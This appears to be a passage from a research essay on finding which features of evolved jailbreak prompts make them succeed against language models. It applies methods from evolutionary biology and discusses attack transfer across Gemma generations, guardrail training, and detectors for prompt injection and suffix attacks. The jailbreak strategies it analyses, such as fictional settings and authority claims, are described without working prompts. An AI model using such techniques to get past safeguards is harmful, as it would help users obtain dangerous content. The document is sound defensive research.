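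In bacteria, restoring a deleted gene helps rule out accidental damage from the deletion. Pasting a deleted passage back into a prompt only recreates the original prompt, so restoring the feature in new words is more informative. Suppose removing a fictional setting lowers success from 60% to 20%. If someone who hasn't seen the original writes a different setting and success returns to about 60%, fictional settings matter in this prompt. If success stays near 20%, the cause was probably some detail of the original passage.

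Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, ran reversion tests in Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A 2003 study by Lenski and colleagues had traced lineages in Avida and found harmful mutations that later became useful. Covert built on this work by following the lineage of the most successful program in each of 50 populations. These lineages contained 22,263 mutations, 626 of which reduced fitness by more than 1% when they arose. For each of the 626, Covert undid the mutation in every descendant that carried it and measured the descendant's fitness again.

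In 158 cases the harmful mutation had hitchhiked, meaning that the descendants were fitter than the program in which it arose but would have been fitter still without it. In 106 cases a later mutation had made the harmful one beneficial, so removing it lowered fitness. Hitchhikers lasted a median of two steps in the lineage, compared with 30 for the mutations that had become beneficial. Of the 53 mutations still present at the end, 36 were beneficial and one was a hitchhiker.

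Prompt searches probably keep more of their hitchhikers than Covert's populations did. Each of those populations had 10,000 programs and about 45,000 generations to lose them, while a prompt search may stop after a few generations.

In all 106 reversals, comparing the parent with its child would have classified the mutation as harmful, which was correct when it arose but wrong for the later program. A feature that lowers a prompt's success when it first appears can likewise become a driver after further changes. The reversion test should therefore use the attack that the researcher wants to explain, even if the log records exactly what happened when the feature arose.

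Covert also ran populations in which the software blocked every harmful mutation, and these ended up less fit than unrestricted populations. A later paper by Covert and colleagues, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), concludes that some harmful mutations let populations reach improvements they could not otherwise have reached. A search that discards every child with a lower score than its parent would miss such improvements.

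### Adding a feature to an ancestor

An insertion test adds the feature to an ancestor that lacks it. In the invented tree of sixteen prompts, the researcher would write two new versions of the seed, one with only the greeting and one with only the fictional setting, to separate their effects.

Insertion and reversion can give different answers about the same feature, and the combination is informative.

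| | Adding it to the ancestor raises success | Adding it to the ancestor changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it from the descendant lowers success | It works without the other inherited features | It needs another inherited feature |
| Removing it from the descendant changes nothing | The descendant has a backup | It is probably a passenger |

The last cell includes "probably" because both tests can miss a feature that matters when an attack contains two combinations that each work on their own. Suppose an attack works if it has both A and B, or both C and D, and it has all four. Removing A leaves C and D in place, so the attack still works, and adding A to the ancestor does nothing without B.

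### Using the tree to choose the edits

The number of possible combinations doubles with each feature. If an attack has 12 features that its seed lacked, there are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, combinations to test. If the log records a rise in success from 5% to 60% on a single branch with three changes, testing every combination of those changes takes only eight versions of the parent. Features that a test for repeated origins has picked out are also good candidates for these experiments.

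The changes on the branch where success rose may work only in combination with an older feature. The tree doesn't show whether they do, so the researcher can test this by adding the same three changes to the seed. If the attack still fails, an earlier feature is also necessary. To find it, the researcher can try the changes in an ancestor halfway between the seed and the parent, then keep halving the range that remains. With 16 generations between the seed and the parent, four such tests would locate the step that made the difference, provided there was only one.

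### When two features work only together

Suppose an attack contains a fictional setting and a claim of authority, and a researcher measures all four combinations:

| | No claim of authority | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| No fictional setting | 0% | 0% |
| Fictional setting | 0% | 60% |

Removing either the setting or the claim lowers the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points, from 60% to zero. Reported separately, these two effects add up to 120 points, even though the attack succeeds only 60% of the time. Inserting either feature alone into a seed prompt that has neither would show no effect.

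This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present. With $p_{AB}$ as the success rate with both features, $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the rates with one, and $p_0$ as the rate with neither, its size is

$$I = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0.$$

Here $I$ is 60 points. If either feature were enough alone, the three versions with at least one feature would all succeed 60% of the time, and $I$ would be −60 points. When $I$ is zero, each feature adds the same amount with or without the other.

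Reporting the whole table is better than dividing the credit equally, at 30 points per feature. Equal shares add up to the correct total, but no edit to this attack changes its success by 30 points.

Covert found a three-way version of this in Avida. Three mutations together let a program perform the most complex rewarded task, and undoing any one of them removed the ability. One of the three had made no difference when it arose but cut fitness by well over half when Covert put it into the ancestor by itself, so its effect depended on which of the others were present.

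Whether features with a moderate interaction seem to reinforce each other or interfere can also depend on the scale. Suppose a prompt succeeds 10% of the time with neither feature, 20% with either one and 33% with both. Adding the two gains of 10 points predicts 30%, so the features seem to reinforce each other, but a logistic model multiplies the odds and predicts 36%, so they seem to interfere. Researchers should choose the scale before looking at the results. For the fictional setting and the claim of authority, the choice makes no practical difference.

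### Twelve transformations in pairs

The closest experiment on language models is in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, by Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026). They took 12 simple ways of rewriting a harmful request, such as translating it, paraphrasing it or giving it a fictional setting, and applied every ordered pair to 520 requests. They tested the rewritten requests on three older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model.

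Most of the transformations were weak by themselves. The fictional setting succeeded between 47% and 70% of the time, depending on the model, while the other 11 averaged between 3% and 10%.

Bugnot and colleagues first checked whether traces of both transformations were still visible in the final prompt. Often they weren't, because changing a request's characters or encoding first frequently left nothing for the second transformation to act on. The researchers excluded the half of the pairs in which both changes survived least often, then looked for pairs that succeeded more often than either transformation alone. On each model, only about 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) met both criteria, and none met them on all three models.

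The paper does not divide the remaining pairs into those that interfered and those that made no difference, but it gives the direction of change for the 11 pairs that begin with one transformation. It marks seven of these as gains on GPT-3.5, two on DeepSeek and one on GPT-4, and the rest for each model as losses.

The result is a reason not to assume that the effects of features are additive. Biologists have also been surprised by how mutations combine. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that an experiment with bacteria contradicted an influential theory that random mutations tend to interact synergistically, and that Lenski later found the same with digital organisms.

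The fictional setting also shows how a successful lineage can mislead. When Bugnot and colleagues added the fictional setting after a weaker transformation, success often rose well above that of the weaker transformation alone, but stayed below that of the fictional setting alone. In a search log, this would look like steady progress from parent to child, even though the child would do better without the transformation it inherited, much like the programs with hitchhikers in Avida.

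The figure of 5% to 14% is not an exact count of interactions. Two transformations that each raise success from 0% to 10%, and together raise it to 15%, would pass the test, although addition predicts 20%. Calculating $I$ also requires the success rate of the untransformed request, which the paper assumes is low but does not report.

The comparison is also uneven, because the success rate for a pair includes only the prompts in which both changes were still present, while the rates for single transformations include all 520. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard requests, and a transformation succeeds on 20% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 10%. If both changes are still present only in the easy requests, and the pair succeeds on 15% of those, the pair looks better than the single transformation (15% against 10%) but is worse on the easy requests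 (15% against 20%). Comparing success rates on the same requests would fix this.

Chance could also account for some of the winning pairs. The median pair had 134 usable prompts on the DeepSeek model, and a true success rate of 10% measured on that many prompts has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The study counted any advantage over both single transformations, however small. The list therefore probably omits some real reinforcements and includes some results that are due to chance. The broader finding, that most pairs did not beat the better of their two transformations, is much less sensitive to these problems.

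### Rerunning the search from a stored ancestor

Some features make a prompt's descendants more likely to succeed without making the prompt itself more successful. Researchers can detect such a feature with a replay, which starts new searches from ancestors stored before and after the feature appeared.

The best-known replay experiment used bacteria. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli*, all founded from the same strain, and frozen samples every 500 generations. Their food contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. Either an extremely rare mutation had occurred there, or earlier mutations had made the ability more likely to evolve.

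*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes how researchers restarted the population from 16 points in its frozen history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) adds that it never appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. At least one earlier mutation had therefore made the ability easier to evolve. Blount also found that the population had split into three clades, each with bacteria that could evolve the ability, which suggests that more than one earlier mutation was involved.

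Covert's replays in Avida tested a single mutation that had reduced fitness by 9%. Two steps after the mutation, its lineage gained the most complex task and an eightfold increase in fitness. Covert started 20 populations from the program with the mutation and 20 from its parent, and blocked all new harmful mutations in both groups. All 20 populations with the mutation evolved the task, and none of the others did. When Covert allowed new harmful mutations, 13 of 20 populations started from the parent evolved it. All 13 went through a harmful mutation, and nine took the original route. The mutation was therefore a cause of the task's evolution, but populations could also evolve the task by other routes.

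A replay of a prompt search should start from ancestors that don't yet succeed, as the citrate experiment illustrates. In January 2003, before anyone knew about the citrate users, the culture became unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. It turned cloudy again within three weeks. The restart was a kind of replay, but it provided no evidence about earlier mutations because a weak form of the ability had already evolved before generation 31,500.

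Replays could also settle whether some seeds are better ancestors than others, which a single run can't. Blount and colleagues report that in another of Lenski's populations, the lineage that eventually won had been the less fit one early on. Replays showed that it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations, because of an interaction between mutations at two places in the genome. If prompts behave this way, the highest-scoring prompt won't always produce the best descendants.

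Replays require many evaluations. If each search evaluates 2,000 prompts, as Shelar and Desell's did, 20 replays from each of ten ancestors would take 400,000. Starting with only the earliest and latest ancestors would take fewer, and intermediate ones could be added if the results differ. The same model also has to rewrite the prompts throughout, or a later ancestor may seem more promising only because a better model rewrote its descendants. Replays show that something important changed between two ancestors, but not which feature was responsible, so reversion and insertion tests still have to follow.

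### Placebo edits

It is hard to change only one thing in a prompt. Removing a fictional setting also shortens the prompt, may leave an awkward join and can make the harmful request more obvious. The attack might then fail for any of these reasons.

A placebo edit makes the same kind of change without touching the suspected feature. The researcher could remove a passage of similar length that probably doesn't matter, or replace the setting with equally long and fluent text on a neutral subject. Suppose the original attack succeeds 60% of the time, the version without the setting 20%, and the placebo version 50%. Removing the setting lowered success by 40 percentage points, but about 10 of those probably came from the editing itself, so the best estimate of the setting's own effect is 30 points.

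No single placebo controls for every side effect of removing a feature. Deleting a different passage matches the change in length but not the change in meaning, and neutral replacement text may itself change how the target responds. Using both is better, and a result that holds against only one of them is suspect.

Each edit is also only one of many possible wordings. Sending one edited prompt 200 times gives a precise success rate for that wording, but it tests only one example of a prompt without the setting. Ten different edits with 20 trials each would give better evidence about the feature. The same applies to the placebos, and ideally the same person or model writes both kinds of edit without knowing which passage is suspected of causing the failure.

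Researchers then have to check that the edits worked. Bugnot and colleagues used language models to detect whether each transformation was present, and these checks were right about 92% of the time on 266 hand-labelled prompts. If one in twelve "removed" features is still there, the measured effect will be too small. A researcher with only a few dozen edits can read them all instead. It also helps to confirm that every version makes the same harmful request, because an edit that accidentally softens the request may raise success for the wrong reason.

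### How many trials a test needs

Each version of a prompt needs more than one trial because a model's answers vary. The prompts that Hughes and colleagues sent again worked only 30% of the time. With an attack like that, a single trial after an edit will usually fail even if the edit had no effect.

The original prompt needs new trials as well, because luck probably inflated the score that got it chosen. Sending both versions in random order over the same period is safest, in case the provider updates the model during the test.

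Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall from 40% to 20%. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of independent trials for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.16)}{0.04} \approx 79.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 105 trials per version. Detecting an effect half as large, a fall in success from 40% to 30%, takes about 353 trials per version at the original 80% chance.

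Testing both versions on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. Suppose 25% of requests succeed only with the feature and 5% succeed only without it. Removing the feature still lowers the success rate by 20 points, but 51 requests are enough because the difficulty of each request affects both versions equally.

The estimate of the interaction $I$ combines four success rates, each with its own error, so detecting an interaction of 20 points takes roughly twice as many trials per version, and four times as many in total, as detecting a single-feature effect of the same size. A study large enough to find the effects of single features can therefore easily miss the interactions between them.

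A family tree can reduce the number of queries by narrowing down which features to test. Testing 300 features one at a time, with 79 trials for each and 79 for the original prompt, would take 23,779 queries. Testing only the five most promising would take 474. Those five may not include every driver, so some of the saved queries should go towards removing the other 295 features in large groups. If removing a group makes no difference, the group probably contains no driver, unless a backup remains elsewhere in the prompt.

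### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's mistakes usually make real effects look smaller. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of successes but also counts 25% of failures as successes, about the rate Yuan and colleagues found for their judge. True success rates of 40% and 20% then appear as 53% and 39%. Because the measured drop is 14 points instead of 20, the number of trials needed per version rises from 79 to about 195.

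Larger samples solve that problem, but they don't help if the feature affects the judge's error rate. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time with or without a fictional setting. Stories can sound dangerous without containing anything useful, so the judge counts 25% of failed attacks as successes when the answer is a story, but only 5% otherwise. The attack then appears to succeed 39% of the time with the setting and 23% without it. More trials would make this false 16-point effect look more certain.

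An overall accuracy figure can't rule this out. Bugnot and colleagues' judge agreed with the labels in a public safety dataset 94.35% of the time, but it could still have been less accurate for some transformations than for others. Two of the transformations had recorded success rates of 0.0% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 520 requests each, so the judging process can't often have mistaken a plain refusal for a success. But a successful disguise tends to produce partial or fictional answers, which are harder to judge.

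The best check is to have people read a random sample of answers from every version, including ones the judge rejected, and to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. The readers shouldn't know which prompt produced which answer, although a story may give it away. If the error rates differ, the researcher can correct the success rates before comparing them. With $f$ as the share of failures the judge accepts and $s$ as the share of successes it recognises, the corrected rate is

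$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}.$$

For the version with the fictional setting, this gives $(0.39-0.25)/(0.95-0.25)$, or 20%. For the version without it, $(0.23-0.05)/(0.95-0.05)$ is also 20%, so the apparent driver had no effect on the target.

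## Tests on other models and in defences

A reversion test shows a feature's effect on one target model. An attack's success depends on both the attack and the target, so a feature that causes failures in one model may have no effect on another, or on the next version of the same model.

### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested how well evolved attacks carry over between four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. A search program ran three times against each generation, starting from a pool of 400 harmful requests. It sorted attacks into 288 cells by strategy, encoding and type of harm, and kept the highest-scoring attack in each cell. A small language model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

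The first version of the paper gave success rates of 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. Those rates included every answer that wasn't a refusal, even harmless ones. In the revised version of November 2026, Mitra counts only harmful answers as successes, and every rate falls by more than half.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks: answer was not a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
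| Evolved attacks: answer was harmful | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original requests: answer was harmful | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Safety did not improve steadily from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher attack success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, the lowest possible p-value is 10%, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

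Mitra then replayed the attacks evolved on each model generation against the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the replayed attacks produced a harmful answer. Attacks evolved on Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. At most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

On two of the generations, the replayed attacks succeeded less often than the original requests. They succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 11.3% for the originals, and 1.4% to 2.8% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 4.6%. The comparison is rough because the search keeps an attack for every cell it fills, even when no attack in that cell works well. But it suggests that most of what the search added was specific to the model it was attacking.

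Judge errors probably exaggerate the drop, because the search also favours prompts whose answers its judge wrongly labels harmful, and the judge may not make the same mistakes on another model's answers. A larger model confirmed 74% of the harmful verdicts in a small sample. If it confirmed the same share of all the harmful verdicts, Gemma 3's rate would still be about 25%, far above any of the replay rates.

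Replayed attacks avoided a refusal 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, though most of the resulting answers were harmless. A feature that prevents refusals might therefore carry over to other models better than the whole attack does. The study can't confirm this because it replayed complete attacks without removing features one at a time.

The direct check would be to repeat the reversion test on each new target, but the test fails when the attack rarely works there. If the intact attack succeeds only 2% of the time on a second model, removing a feature can barely lower that rate. The researcher would instead have to add the feature to an attack that works on the second model.

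Transfer can also be much higher. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 attacks evolved on an open model. Of these, 28 produced seriously harmful answers from GPT-5, but only seven did so from one Claude model and six from another.

### Targets have relatives too

The two Claude results are probably not independent. Models from one company often share training data and methods, and many open models are modified copies of others. A driver that works on four related models may therefore have only one independent confirmation.

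In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a family tree of 305 language models from their behaviour. They gave every model the same 600 prompts, turned each answer into an embedding, and compressed each model's embeddings into a short list of numbers. They built the tree from the distances between these lists using neighbour joining, as Amalan and colleagues did for malware in MalTree.

Fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training, were usually close to the models they came from. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate 83 documented pairs of relatives from 83 random pairs. On pairs held back for testing, it scored up to 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A rule that treated all models from the same organisation as relatives scored 0.61.

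The effective sample size formula applies to target models as well as attacks. If a feature's measured effects on four models from the same family have a correlation of 0.8, the four results carry as much information as $4/(1+3\times0.8)$, or about 1.2, independent results. Results on four models from different families would be better evidence, although those models may also have learned from much of the same text.

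The 0.8 is invented, and the Gemma results are a reason not to assume that related models always share weaknesses. In Wu and colleagues' tree, Gemma appears to have changed faster than Llama, so its generations may be more distant than their shared name implies. Their method also measures answers to ordinary questions, which may be a poor guide to refusals. *PhyloLM* examined whether distance between models predicts their benchmark scores. A similar study could test whether distance predicts which attacks transfer.

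Comparing closely related models is most useful when their results differ. If a feature is a driver on a base model but a passenger on a fine-tuned copy, the fine-tuning probably caused the difference. This applies Felsenstein's comparison of sister species to the target models.

### Sorting reports into families

A company that receives thousands of reported attacks needs to know which are versions of the same attack. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested two tools for recognising familiar attacks. One compares a new prompt with about 2,400 stored attack prompts, and the other compares it with summaries of the strategies in 30 research papers. If the prompt gets through, another tool checks the target model's answer.

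The strategy tool was enough for strong detection in most of the nine attack families. The exceptions were PAIR and a similar method, TAP, for which comparison with individual prompts was more informative. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the revised prompts, which a short summary doesn't capture.

AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer prompts keep so much of the original template that the full system caught all of them. It caught 78% of TAP attacks and 76% of PAIR attacks on one target. Similarity therefore works less well once a family has drifted from its ancestor. A record of descent could help most with those families, but defenders rarely have the attacker's log. The closest substitute may be the sequence of attempts from a single account.

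Overall, the system detected 93.9% of attacks on that target, compared with 72.0% for the best competing filter. This result mostly reflects detection of known attack families, because the 30 papers include those that introduced PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and one other tested attack, and the stored prompts include examples of PAIR.

A separate experiment started with no stored attacks. Whenever the tool that reads answers caught an attack that the prompt tools had missed, the system stored the prompt. Detection of incoming prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. It improved quickly for attack families with fixed templates and much less for PAIR and TAP.

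### Choosing what to fix first

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found that ranking attacks by success rate, the obvious way to decide which to fix first, only weakly matches how much training on each one improves a model's safety. The paper instead scores an attack by its Shapley value, which is the average safety improvement from adding it to every possible combination of the other attacks. Choosing a whole set of attacks together worked better still.

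Shared ancestry is one likely reason. Suppose attacks A and B are siblings that succeed 60% and 55% of the time because of the same fictional setting, while an unrelated attack C succeeds 30% of the time. Choosing by success rate would mean training on A and B, but training on A and C would address two weaknesses instead of one. A family tree could show this before training, although the paper did not test that.

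Counting how many times a feature arose independently could also help defenders set priorities. If people who had never seen each other's prompts arrived at the same feature, others will probably find it again after the known versions stop working. A defender with limited time could start with features that arose repeatedly and passed a reversion test.

### Training on varied attacks

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail, a separate model that screens prompts before they reach the target, against an attacker that kept evolving. The attacker began with 50 strategies and grew to 200 by collecting new ones from public sources and mutating and recombining those it had. The guardrail trained for 20 rounds, with 500 examples per round. The current attacker disguised half of them, and the rest were in plain form. Nine-tenths of the examples were harmless.

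The finished guardrail recognised an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets. Qi and colleagues compared it with versions that had the same amount of training:

| Training | Harmful prompts recognised |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
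| Evolving attacker without feedback from the guardrail | 91.7% |
| Evolving attacker with feedback | 95.0% |

Qi and colleagues also tested attack families kept out of training. The share of these attacks that got past the guardrail fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. The final share was 38% without feedback and 49% with the original 50 strategies. The held-out prompts came from only 30 strategies, which limits the effective sample size.

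These results support varied and regularly updated training, but they don't isolate the effect of ancestry. Qi and colleagues grouped attacks into families by how they work, so strategies bred from one another can fall into different families. A direct test would train two guardrails on equal numbers of attacks, one using attacks descended from a few ancestors and the other using attacks descended from many.

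Some developers already update guardrails while they are in use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that watches live traffic for new kinds of attack or harmful content and retrains the guardrail when it confirms one. The paper follows the guardrail through six updates.

### Testing detectors on families they haven't seen

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) gives another example of a misleading random split. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a user's message or in a document the model reads. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a detector on some of them. The detector was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the training pool, but 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training and tested on a set that included them,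 accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for calling every prompt malicious.

Adding 24 examples of two of the missing types closed most of the gap, raising accuracy on a subset of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. This suggests that a few examples from each family help more than another thousand from a familiar one. But prompts from the same template are very similar, so 24 examples may cover much more of Akhi's synthetic families than of a real one.

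In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that new examples can also have a drawback. They tested detectors that read a target model's internal signals, including one that compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. That detector missed almost all attacks of a type that adds a suffix to the request, so the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts in that style. They reset the detector each time to flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

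| Target model | Suffix attacks detected, before and after | Average for 11 other families, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% → 71% | 61% → 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 79% → 73% |
| Mistral | 44% → 32% | 47% → 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% → 100% | 56% → 49% |

On three of the models, the detector got better at detecting one family and slightly worse at detecting the others. On Mistral, it got worse at detecting every family. A defender who tested only the newly added family would have missed the losses on the others.

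A score averaged over all thresholds can also hide such failures. On Llama-3, the original detector scored 0.918 out of 1 at ranking suffix attacks above harmless prompts, yet it caught only one in 500 of them at the threshold in use. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. Researchers should report the detection rate for each family at a fixed false-alarm rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, none of the four types of internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

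The published suffix attacks were also pseudoreplicated, because they all made the same underlying request. Tehabsim and colleagues made 850 new versions with different requests and got similar results. When they then removed the suffix, in effect a reversion test on a detector, detection rose from 0.7% to 97% on Llama-3 but only from 2% to 7% on Vicuna. What drives evasion therefore depends on the detector and the model, just as what drives an attack's success depends on the target.

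Detectors have their own version of passenger features. Fomin trained a classifier on 18 datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If $w_j$ is the weight the classifier gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is left out, while a value near or below zero means it was useful because of one source, such as the formatting of a collection where every prompt is an attack. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this second kind. Leaving out one lineage at a time would identify features that are useful only within a single family, although a feature could pass that test without causing safety failures.

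Some detectors do generalise to unseen families of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and detected 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. All four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so they may share features that a detector can recognise. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well detectors generalise across attacks with more varied aims.

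*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a paper on AI agents, has a good design for such tests. It holds out each of seven attack families in turn, along with harmless activity from the same machines, and calculates margins of error by resampling related sessions together.

All these studies group prompts into families by mechanism, aim or source dataset. Two prompts with different mechanisms can still descend from the same template, so holding out one mechanism may leave close relatives of the held-out prompts in the training data. Where a log of the prompts' ancestry exists, splitting the data by lineage would avoid this.

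### Blocking the wrong feature

If a defender blocks the greeting in the invented tree, the filter will also block polite users, and attackers can evade it by deleting the greeting. Until they do, the filter will catch unmodified copies of the attack, so a passenger can be a useful temporary signature. A driver is a better long-term target because removing it weakens the attack.

But a driver isn't necessarily a good thing to block either, because ordinary users' prompts may contain it too. Many people write fiction, for example. A reversion test shows whether a feature causes attacks to succeed, but not whether it distinguishes attackers from ordinary users. For a common feature such as a fictional setting, it makes more sense to train the target to refuse the harmful request inside the story than to reject stories.

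As an example of this danger, Chang and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts, including requests for a one-day itinerary in Rome and a coding exercise for interns. Both of these requests resembled role-play or travel prompts in a public collection of jailbreaks, and the matching prompts also look fairly harmless.

Even a filter that flags only 1.6% of harmless prompts can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in 1,000 is an attack. With Chang and colleagues' rates for incoming prompts, a filter would catch 931 attacks and flag 15,984 harmless prompts, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate can also be higher on real traffic than on test data. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector to flag 5% of a standard set of harmless prompts, but it flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts,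 depending on the model.

Training a guardrail on harmless prompts that contain the suspected features helps it accept harmless prompts that look alarming. Qi and colleagues' guardrail accepted 80% of a set of such prompts, compared with 59% when disguised harmless examples were left out of its training and 25% when all harmless examples were left out. The latter two versions caught more attacks, so they would have looked better if judged on detection rates alone.

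### Attackers adapt

Once a defence is public, attackers can search for prompts that get around it. In a limited test of this, Chang and colleagues took 1,440 attacks and replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of these attacks, 232 got past the comparison with stored prompts, 48 also got past the strategy tool, and 20 succeeded against the target. The success rate was 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for the original wording.

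Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have damaged whatever made the attacks work. If so, the changes that hid a prompt from the filter also made it less effective against the target, which is what a defender would hope for from a filter aimed at drivers. But the rewriting stopped as soon as a prompt got past the first tool, with no attempt to beat the second. A real attacker would try to beat both. Fomin cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

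DARWIN shows the same pattern over time. The attacker with 150 strategies beat the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time, while later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better. Regular updates make old attacks less effective, but attackers can still develop new ones. Defenders who know the drivers may slow attackers down, but attackers can replace one driver with another, and an attack that already has a backup driver can work without being changed.

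### Drivers are useful to attackers too

A list of confirmed drivers would show attackers which parts of a prompt to keep. DARWIN shows that material used for defence can also be used for attacks. The 200 strategies used to train the guardrail also produced harmful answers from GPT-5.5 for 93.7% of the requests in a standard test set. Qi and colleagues have published both the code and the strategies.

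Attackers can find working prompts through selection without knowing what causes them to work. A list of causal features would speed up their search and perhaps suggest combinations to try. Defenders gain more from an explanation because they have to stop attacks they haven't seen. The low transfer between Gemma generations also suggests that some findings would soon lose their value to attackers, and to defenders as well.

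The risk of publishing these findings depends heavily on how much detail is released. Broad categories, effect sizes and counts of independent origins are enough for other researchers to check the statistics. Exact prompts and the results of each edit are more useful to an attacker, so it seems sensible to give them to the developer first and keep them private at least until a retest shows that the weakness is gone.

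### Does ancestry add anything to clustering?

None of these defence studies compares grouping prompts by ancestry with grouping them by similar text. Clustering by similar text is probably enough for some jobs. A filter that blocks copies only has to detect that two prompts are alike, and a team sorting reports can tolerate a few mistakes.

Tracing ancestry should work better than clustering prompts by text distance when related prompts no longer look alike, when unrelated prompts look alike, or when the number of separate origins matters. The advantage would shrink if researchers had to infer the ancestry tree from the same text distances that the clustering uses.

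A search with a complete log would allow a fair comparison of three ways to divide its prompts into training and test sets: at random, by text cluster and by recorded lineage. Researchers could train the same detector on each split, then run a new search from different seeds and see which test score came closest to the detector's performance on the new attacks.

A second experiment could compare ways of choosing features. One team would use the tree to pick ten candidate drivers, another would pick the ten features that best separate successful clusters from failed ones, and a third would pick ten at random. Reversion tests, with the same number of queries for each list, would show which list contained the most drivers. If the tree's list contained no more than the clusters' list, defenders could skip reconstructing ancestry.
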